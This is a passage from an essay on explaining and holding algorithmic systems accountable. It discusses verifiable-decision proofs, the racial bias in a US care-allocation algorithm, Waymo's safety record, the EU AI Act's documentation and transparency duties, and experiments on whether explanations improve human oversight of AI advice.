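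4. Anyone can check the proof. If the person challenges the decision, a court can order the operator to reveal f, x and y and can confirm that they match the commitments.

Kroll and colleagues show why the timing of the first step matters by imagining a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their tax returns will contain and writes a rule that selects them. It could not do this if it had to commit to the rule long before the returns arrived. Rules that involve chance, such as those for a visa lottery, need a further safeguard, because an operator could try many sets of random numbers and keep the one it liked. The operator must draw the numbers from a source it does not control, or combine its own with numbers from other people.

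If every decision refers to the same commitment, the proofs show that the operator used the same rule for everyone and fixed it in advance. Kroll and colleagues make clear that the proofs do not show that the rule is a good one. A hospital could commit to an alarm that ignores everyone over 80 and then prove that the alarm had followed this rule for every patient. The proofs also do not show that the data were accurate, so a proof would still be valid if a nurse had typed in the wrong temperature.

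An operator can extend the method to prove some properties of the rule itself, for instance that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. But a rule with this property could still disadvantage women through other inputs, such as part-time work.

In 2017 Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. Researchers have since extended such proofs to very large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a 32-billion-parameter language model produced a given text from a given prompt. On a single graphics processor, a proof for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *zkComposer* (2026) describes the delay as a serious drawback for anyone waiting for an answer.

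Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public. Solberg compares them with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters. But by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token and does not distinguish a reply the operator cut short from a complete, shorter one. Sable also requires the operator to run a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. In one test, that version's highest-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions, so accuracy tests of the original would not fully apply to the version covered by the proof.

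Proofs about training could connect a developer's account of how it made a model to the model it sells. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a method for this on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving time rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, much more slowly than model size. But these times cover only some of the calculations involved, and only for a sample of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of such a model's training data.

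The sepsis alarm is tiny compared with any of these models, so the computation needed for proofs would probably not prevent a hospital from using them. Whether they are worth having depends on what the hospital's critics suspect. The hospital could use proofs to answer a family who thought that staff had secretly changed the threshold, but not one who thought the threshold was too high.

### Bias in the choice of what to predict

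A rule that an operator applies consistently can still be unfair because of what its designers trained it to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found an example in software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, including help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

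The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

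The software did not use race as an input. The bias arose because its designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and discrimination and mistrust within the health system. An accurate forecast of costs therefore tended to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

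To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model trained on costs.

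The researchers did all this without examining the original model's internals. They had its inputs and outputs, knew its objective and could see what later happened to the patients. A model-level explanation might have told them less. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that such an explanation could identify a patient's past costs as an important input without revealing that low costs may indicate unmet need. Recognising that requires knowing how race and money affect access to care, which is domain-causal knowledge about a society rather than a disease.

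Documentation might not have prevented the bias, however, because the use of costs was no secret. Obermeyer and colleagues note that it was standard in the industry, and that the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The manufacturer could have stated its objective truthfully and justified it, since the programme was partly meant to save money. A regulator who knew only that might well have approved the system. The bias became visible only when researchers compared the scores with patients' health, separately for each race. A designer's test records should therefore show how the system performs at both its objective and its purpose.

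### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers doubt that users need an explanation of a system that works. In 2020 Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying belief in an output, and that they can often achieve these in other ways. The research on the care programme supports her point about discrimination. The relevant theory of justified belief is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For example, people are justified in believing what they see even if they don't know how the eye works.

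In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medical AI. They argue that explaining an opaque algorithm with a second algorithm does not solve the problem, since the second may be just as opaque and users then need a reason to trust it. This is a fair objection to many post-hoc explanations, but it has less force against counterfactuals, which people can check on the original model.

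Durán and Jongsma ask for more than the simplest form of reliabilism, which would let a designer answer every question by pointing to a good track record. They list four signs of reliability: a history of successful use, checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether its results reflect the thing it models or are an artefact of the model, and the judgement of experts. They also consider reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on a result. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could be putting safety first, and the algorithm's reliability does not settle which of them is right.

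Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has an unusually long driving record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November, however, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

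The record and the failures are compatible. The 82 per cent figure counts injury crashes, so a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone does not affect it. The figure is also an average over all the miles the cars have driven, very few of which involve a closed freeway. Even a perfect record in a rare situation proves little. If a car has handled a situation n times without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 3/n, because a system with that failure rate would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of such a run:

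(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05.

If Waymo's cars had passed 300 closures without a mistake, their failure rate could still be 1 per cent. The company gives more than half a million rides a week. If one ride in 5,000 met a closure, there would be about 100 such encounters a week and perhaps one failure. (The closure figures are invented.) The record is also less informative about deaths than about injuries. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

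A system's record also partly reflects its earlier versions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, a Carscoops article, reported in November 2026 that one of the two faults had no fix yet. When Waymo fixes it, the repaired cars will differ from the ones that drove the 270 million miles. The difference may be small and for the better, but the company would have to show this by testing the new version.

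Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the kinds of road they have mostly driven on, although an outsider should check how the company chose its comparison group. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis on city streets has good reason to weigh this record heavily. But the record does not show how the designers meant the cars to recognise a closure, whether they tested this, or why a car would try to pass a police roadblock. California's response was similarly limited, and a week later the cars were still carrying passengers on city streets.

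Durán and Jongsma's version of reliabilism handles this case better, because expert judgement and tests under unusual conditions could reveal a weakness before the accident statistics did. But the designers would have to explain which conditions they tested, which experts they consulted and what they did with the advice. This more plausible form of reliabilism therefore requires a good deal of procedural interpretability.

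### When the paperwork is in order

A common worry about procedural accounts is that firms will produce excellent documents for bad systems. This has happened with assurance cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had treated the task as paperwork. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years, and had written the argument to fit that assumption.

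Tests can mislead too. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. An outsider who saw only the results would have found them satisfactory.

Defenders of procedural accounts can reply that this is a reason to check the documents, since a forum would have even less to question without them. Some checks take fairly little effort. If designers commit to a test plan before they run the tests, using the same kind of digital envelope as for a decision rule, they cannot quietly drop the tests that went badly. A forum can also ask them what evidence would have stopped the release. If they cannot name any, they probably wrote the assurance case after deciding to release the system.

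These checks would not have revealed the racial bias in the care programme, where the manufacturer may have believed everything it said. Outsiders found the bias by using patients' records to answer a question the manufacturer had not asked. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they worked with a hospital that had the data. They point out that most researchers cannot, because large commercial algorithms are proprietary. The reply to the worry about paperwork is therefore convincing only if the forum, or somebody acting for it, can obtain data and run its own tests.

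### What a procedural account can tell one family

The family of the woman with the kidney infection might object that a procedural account describes the alarm in general and not her case. The hospital can show them her score, the threshold and the reasons for it, and prove that it used the same rule for her as for everybody else. It can also tell them that it expected the alarm to miss four in ten patients with sepsis, but it can't tell them why the alarm missed her.

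Durán and Jongsma would say that doctors need to be able to explain the treatments a system suggests and what they involve, but not the algorithm. That may be enough for a patient choosing between treatments, but this family has no choice left to make. A better reply is that doctors often cannot explain individual outcomes. When a vaccine fails to protect someone, they can usually say how often this happens and what precautions they took, and few people would call them unaccountable for not knowing more.

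The comparison is only partly apt, because the designers can run the network again but nobody can replay a patient's immune response. Ratti and Graves did not present their proposal as a substitute for understanding the algorithm, and they thought worries about its opacity were justified. Good procedures also let people investigate a single case later. If the designers kept the exact version of the model and the data it received that night, they can still test whether the missing antibiotic order kept the woman's score down. They can't do this if the next update overwrote that version.

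## What the law asks designers to explain before release

The sepsis alarm's makers can re-run the woman's case only if they kept what they need to do it, and designers have often been free to decide what to keep. The EU AI Act will make many of these decisions legal duties. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market, it will have to analyse the risks, document how it built the system, make sure the system can keep logs, write instructions for deployers and make human oversight possible.

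### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI embedded in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The sepsis alarm would come under the later date if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

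Systems already on the market before the date the rules apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has sold one unit by then, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage improvements. A provider that redesigned its alarm to stop it relying on antibiotic orders might have to meet all the new duties, while a competitor that left the same fault in place would not.

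### Five provisions and the kinds of explanation they require

The European Commission's online edition of the amended Act sets out the duties in Article 9 (risk management), Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation), Article 12 (logs), Article 13 (information for deployers) and Article 14 (human oversight).

| Provision | Decisive words | Kind of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | Procedural, but the work needs domain-causal knowledge |
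| Article 11 and Annex IV | "what the system is designed to optimise for" | Procedural, with a small model-level part |
| Article 12 | "automatic recording of events" | Procedural |
| Article 13 | "to interpret a system's output" | Procedural or model-level, depending on the reading |
| Article 14 | "interpretation tools and methods available" | Procedural, and model-level where overseers need it |

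None of the five provisions requires a designer to explain an output by its causes in the world. Designers will still need causal knowledge to comply, mostly because of Article 9.

### Foreseeing risks

Article 9 requires providers to identify the risks a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, reduce them, and revise the analysis as evidence from actual use arrives. It covers only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through the system's design or information for deployers. This is close to the earlier test of whether someone who knew about a kind of failure could have taken a precaution.

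A provider cannot identify reasonably foreseeable risks by studying the model alone. The makers of the pneumonia model, for example, needed medical knowledge to foresee the danger to asthmatics. How much of this knowledge the law expects is less clear, because a risk is reasonably foreseeable only relative to what a competent person in the field would know, and for sepsis that is often disputed.

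Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it or by what standard. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, proposes a standard for one part of this judgment, the system's accuracy. The system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a conventional technical system if one is in common use and outperforms people. A provider whose system falls short would have to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks. The proposal is sensible where people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Schnurr admits that this is often impossible in recruitment, where there is no agreed way to tell whether an employer chose the best candidate.

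Before release, providers must test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the provider sets the thresholds, and a threshold means little without a large enough test. Suppose the alarm's designers decide in advance that it must catch at least 55 per cent of sepsis cases, and it catches 30 of the 50 in their test, or 60 per cent. The usual margin of error is

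1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136,

or about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46 per cent. With 600 caught out of 1,000, the margin would be 3 points and the alarm would clearly pass. An inspector should therefore ask how the designers chose the size of the test as well as the threshold.

### The technical file

Annex IV comes close to the descriptions and justifications that Ratti and Graves wanted from developers. The file must include the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", the origin of the training data, how people labelled it, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply with the Act. The alarm's designers would have to document and justify their choice to train it to predict billing for sepsis. To justify that choice, they would need to know how hospital billing relates to the disease.

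The racial bias in the American care programme is a useful test of these rules. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for particular groups, measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts" and an argument that the chosen metrics are appropriate. A provider that reported how well its system predicted costs could have met the first requirement with figures that looked about equal for Black and white patients. But the file must also give the system's expected accuracy "in relation to its intended purpose". If that purpose was to find patients who needed extra care, an assessor could have demanded a comparison of the predictions with patients' health, which would have revealed the bias. If the provider had described the purpose as reducing costs, the assessor would have had a weaker case. Much therefore depends on how the provider words the purpose and whether anybody challenges it.

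Annex IV also has model-level requirements, under which the file must cover the system's "general logic" and the "relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the learned weights, and nobody could usefully describe the relevance of a million of them. The drafters presumably meant inputs or settings. Even on that reading, a provider could comply by ranking the alarm's inputs by overall importance, which would not explain why the woman scored 22.

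Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This requirement partly fills the gap in Ratti and Graves's scheme, which did not record who made each choice. However, the person who signs a test report may not be the one who decided to release the system.

Under the amended Act, a company that turns another firm's product into a high-risk system becomes the provider. The original firm must then give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and allow technical access for testing. The original firm can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help they will provide. These rules reduce the problem of many hands, since the provider can no longer plausibly claim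 that it had no right to ask its suppliers for information.

Smaller firms may use a simplified form for the technical file, and the 2026 amendments extend this option to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small businesses. The form may save a start-up much work, but a short file does not necessarily mean low risk, because a small firm's alarm can run in many hospitals.

The technical file is meant for regulators and outside assessors, so *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which examined the Commission's original proposal, treated it as explainability for the sake of compliance. Deployers receive only some of the information, in the instructions for use. Schnurr thinks this makes the instructions easier to read and protects trade secrets, as long as enough detail remains for deployers to learn something useful.

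### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, it lists the minimum contents of these records, including the times of use, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, including the sepsis alarm, the records need only cover events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system. The article does not expressly require records of the model version or the patient's data, although investigators would need both to re-run her case. A provider could hardly claim that they are irrelevant to finding out whether the alarm is dangerous, but an explicit rule would be better.

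*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full technical log is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what or from oversight that nobody carries out. The log of the woman's case might show a score of 22 and no alert, but not whether a nurse looked at the score and felt reassured by it, which could matter more. If the log also recorded what staff do, however, a hospital could use it to shift blame onto the nurse.

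### The dispute over Article 13

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must, "where applicable", include information to help deployers interpret the output and describe what the system can provide to help explain it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these articles require explanations of individual outputs or only good instructions.

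*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguished global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local explanations, which concern one output. It found that the Commission's 2021 proposal required only global explanations, but argued that providers would probably need local ones as well, because overseers have to evaluate individual results and the people affected may want to contest them. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) went further, arguing that Article 14's mention of interpretation tools appeared to require explanations produced after a decision.

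The final Act supports this side a little more than the proposal did, because it adds items on explaining and interpreting the output to the list of what the instructions must contain.

Other scholars see a weaker duty. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the proposed Act did not oblige providers to make data processing entirely traceable, and that it arguably contained no duty of explainability even for high-risk systems. They added that it did not specify what interpretability required technically. Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about the final Act, citing Panigutti and colleagues' similar reading of the proposal. In Schnurr's view, good information about a system's characteristics, limits and risks will generally satisfy Article 13, and providers would need a readable model or post-hoc explanations only where nothing else could adequately reduce a particular risk.

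The Act's preamble fits this view. Under Recital 72, deployers should be able to understand how a system works, evaluate its functionality and know its strengths and limitations, all of which are general. Schnurr also supports the view on practical grounds, because post-hoc explanations can be unreliable and regulators could not easily set a minimum level of interpretability without an accepted way to measure it. Schnurr suggests that telling deployers how uncertain an output is may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than explaining the output.

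One of Schnurr's reasons, that readable models are normally less accurate, is more doubtful. Rudin disputes it, and the pneumonia and reoffending records support her view. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in a lighter duty. According to the paper, these members bear no responsibility for its contents, and Bordt and colleagues independently reached a similar reading.

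Much of the disagreement comes from the word "interpret", which has two senses. In the first, a doctor can interpret a thermometer reading of 39.5 degrees if she knows what the number means and how far to trust it, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works or why the patient has a fever. In the same sense, a nurse could interpret a sepsis score of 22 if the instructions stated that 3 in 100 patients with such a score later develop sepsis (an invented figure) and that the score is less reliable for patients without antibiotic orders. In the second sense, the nurse would need to know why this patient received that score. Schnurr cites a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that uses "interpretability" for both.

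Schnurr defends the weaker duty partly by arguing that general information helps people infer why a model produced a particular output. This is not very convincing, because a nurse who knows the alarm's accuracy and the source of its training data still cannot tell which facts about the woman kept her score low. A better argument is that nurses often don't need to know this, because they only have to decide whom to check first.

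That argument does not work for Herbert, the manager who needed the reasons for April's low ranking. Article 14 requires that people like him be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and general instructions would not tell him when to do so. The most plausible reading of Article 13 is therefore that it requires an explanation of an output where safe use depends on a person recognising individual mistakes, but not of every output. Whether such explanations help people recognise mistakes is an empirical question.

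Providers that explain individual outputs also have to decide how to present the explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard way of communicating explanations of individual decisions and argues that it could help satisfy Article 13. It could also help with the separate right to an explanation that Article 86 gives people affected by a decision. A card would be most useful if it named the explanation method and any baseline, because the baseline mattered so much in the loan example.

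### The missing standards

EU product law usually leaves details of this kind to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. For the AI Act, the bodies responsible are CEN and CENELEC, which plan several standards, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, the delay in preparing the standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

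The delay matters most to firms that hope to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products. If the product contains high-risk AI, however, they may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or official substitutes that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Annex IV also requires providers that have not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail how they met the requirements. Without standards, designers will have to write this extra explanation and will find it harder to judge what will satisfy a regulator.

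The Commission can also issue guidelines, but its May 2026 draft does not settle the dispute. According to the Maltese data protection regulator, the draft concerns which systems count as high-risk (IDPC, *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The amended Act also provides for guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could define "interpret". Schnurr would prefer separate guidance for each field, specifying the uses for which designers must provide a readable model or post-hoc explanations. This seems right, because the nurse's task is so different from Herbert's. But a standard can encourage designers to show that they followed it instead of defending their choices, a risk familiar from the Nimrod safety case.

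### Who can question the provider

Before release, often no outside body can question a provider about its file. Among the listed uses, the Act provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, so a company that sells credit-scoring software will check its own compliance. For medical devices and other products that already need an outside assessment, that assessment will also cover the AI requirements.

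National authorities can demand the documents later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain them through those authorities. Regulation 2026/1744 also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, power over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model developed within the provider's own corporate group, and over systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. The office may order these companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and its inspectors may question staff. If a company gives incomplete answers during an inspection, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover until it complies.

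This comes much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. The Regulation does not say what kind of explanation the office may demand. A company cannot supply a model-level explanation that nobody knows how to produce, but the office could still ask what the company did to find one and why it released the system without one.

### Aviation, medical devices and banking

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft systems, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Aviation engineers traditionally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, which they cannot do with learned weights. Under EASA's alternative, "learning assurance", they justify the process that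 produced the weights. They have to show that their data cover the conditions the system will operate in, that the training was sound, and that the installed version behaves like the one they tested. EASA also distinguished explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for pilots and air traffic controllers, who have to act on them quickly. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

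In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices describe the model, its data, its risks, its performance in different groups of patients, and their plans for monitoring it. Congress also gave designers a reason to explain individual outputs when it exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations. But in guidance from 2022, the FDA treated sepsis alarm software as a device, so adding an explanation would not have been enough to exempt it from review.

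In 2011, before the current wave of machine learning, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on the risks of relying on models. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand a model, are independent of those who built it and have enough influence to get it changed. They also expected banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, and to show that the theory behind it was sound.

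Regulators revise guidance like this, and later versions may differ from the dated texts compared here.

| Sector and text | What designers or users of the system explain | To whom | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA concept paper, 2024 | How data, training and tests support the safety claim, and relevant information about outputs | Certifiers, engineers and investigators, and pilots or controllers during use | Procedural, with model-level explanations suited to each audience |
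| Medical devices: FDA draft guidance, 2025 | The model, data, performance, risks and monitoring plan | FDA reviewers, and users through the labelling | Procedural |
| Bank models: US guidance, 2011 | The model's theory, assumptions, limits and results in use | Independent reviewers in the bank, its board and government examiners | Procedural, with domain knowledge and some model-level understanding |

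Unlike the others, the bank guidance creates a forum inside the organisation that uses the model. Internal reviewers can question a model before it affects any customers, and they know the business better than most outsiders. But they work for the bank, so government examiners still have to check whether their challenges lead to changes. The sepsis alarm could benefit from a similar review by doctors who had no part in building it and who could delay its release.

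### General-purpose models

A firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's language model cannot explain choices that the other company kept secret. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses this problem. Developers that sign it agree to fill in a standard form describing the model's architecture and size, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. They give some of this information to firms that build on the model, and regulators can request more.

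Developers of the most capable models also agree to report to the AI Office on severe risks. In the report, they must justify accepting the remaining risks and state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This is similar to asking the people who wrote an assurance case what evidence would have stopped the release.

The code has limited legal force. Under Regulation 2026/1744, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, unlike following a harmonised standard, although developers can rely on the code if the Commission finds it adequate. The code's documentation requirements are almost entirely procedural and do not oblige a developer to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

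## Whether explanations help human overseers, and where the blame falls

Providers will often meet the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act by putting a person between the system and the decision. A nurse looks at the sepsis alarm's scores, and a manager like Herbert reads the ranking before he hires anyone. This person is supposed to notice the system's mistakes and overrule them. Designers often add explanations of individual outputs to make this easier, and researchers have run many experiments to test whether the explanations help.

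### Buijsman's case against accuracy alone

London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma all hold, in different ways, that a sufficiently reliable system can be acceptable without explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to answer them on their own terms by considering only outcomes. In high-risk settings, a person usually decides what to do with a system's output before it affects anyone, so the outcome depends on that decision. People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong output and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. If they do either often enough, a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions.

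Buijsman adds that organisations need explanations to correct mistakes over time, because a firm that does not know why its system failed will struggle to prevent the same failure. But Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking. Even engineers who know the cause can often do little except retrain the network on different data.

Two experiments prominent in the argument about reliance found real problems, but the original papers support Buijsman less well than their summaries in *Accuracy is not all you need!* suggest.

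### Hotel reviews

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. For half of the participants, the researchers also used LIME to identify and highlight the words that had most influenced the AI.

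| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong and they were right | 28.1% | 30.6% |

The system was 86 per cent accurate on such reviews in general, but the researchers deliberately chose reviews for the experiment so that its advice was right on only half of them. Anyone who followed all of it would have scored 50 per cent, which is worse than the participants did on their own. The first column therefore doesn't support Buijsman's reading that people gained nothing from a system with 86 per cent accuracy because they ignored it.

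The last two rows are more informative. Without highlights, participants adopted the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With highlights, they adopted more of the right answers, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). An overseer's job is to reject the wrong answers, and participants were no better at that with highlights.

### Recruiters with better and worse systems

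For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from tests in an international survey. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received AI predictions that were perfect, right about 85 per cent of the time or right about 75 per cent of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate theirs were. The analysis covers the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

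According to the paper's summary, recruiters with the 85 per cent system were less accurate than those with the 75 per cent system, and Buijsman repeats this claim. The detailed results support it only weakly. Recruiters without AI made the right choice 72 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent system raised this by about 2 percentage points and the 75 per cent system by about 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The evidence favouring the 75 per cent system was stronger only on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). On average, neither group did worse than the recruiters without AI.

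The finding about effort is firmer. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent system spent nine or ten seconds longer, while those with the 85 per cent system spent about a second less. The better system therefore seemed to make people less careful than the worse one did. Its users must still have rejected more good advice than bad, because they got about 74 per cent of their decisions right and would have gained about ten points by following every recommendation. None of the recruiters received explanations, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not test whether explanations would help.

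### When a human check makes the results worse

Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for when a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. In simplified notation, it is

r × W > (1 − a) × C.

W is the number of cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and r is the share of these in which the person keeps their answer. C is the number of cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and a is the share of these in which the person accepts the advice. The left side is the number of AI errors that the person corrects, and the right side is the number of errors that the person introduces by rejecting good advice.

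Suppose a system is right about 850 of 1,000 job applicants, a recruiter working alone would be right about 700, and their errors are unrelated. Then W is 0.70 × 150 = 105 and C is 0.30 × 850 = 255. If the recruiter responds to advice as the participants with highlights did in the hotel experiment,

errors corrected: 0.694 × 105 ≈ 73

errors introduced: 0.611 × 255 ≈ 156.

Together, the recruiter and the system get 850 + 73 − 156 = 767 applicants right. With the rates for participants who saw no highlights, the total is about 746. Explanations help slightly, but the firm would do better still without the recruiter. These figures are only an illustration, because a real recruiter would probably trust an 85 per cent system more than those participants trusted theirs.

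The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, though they often are not. A nurse who overrules a low sepsis score and checks the patient may save a life, and if she is wrong, she has wasted a few minutes. A hospital may therefore have good reason to keep a nurse who introduces more errors than she corrects.

### Explanations people can check

Other experiments with feature attribution have mostly been discouraging. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, concluded from earlier studies that such explanations rarely improve people's reliance on AI and that explanations sometimes make it worse. A participant quoted in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) explained that most of the words the AI highlighted in hotel reviews did not help them tell real reviews from fake ones.

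Telling people how accurate a system is may help more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an older hotel-review experiment and found that people did better with accuracy figures than with heatmaps of influential words. Only the accuracy figures showed them how often to expect the AI to be right. This fits Schnurr's suggestion that information about uncertainty can be more useful than an explanation. But people do not adjust much to such figures. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

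Buijsman replies that the failed experiments are weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve. In some of them, people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do next, so the explanations had not made them understand it. This is a fair point about understanding, but designers can give overseers only the kinds of explanation that exist.

Some explanations do help overseers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this view, many explanations fail because checking them is as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent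 of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

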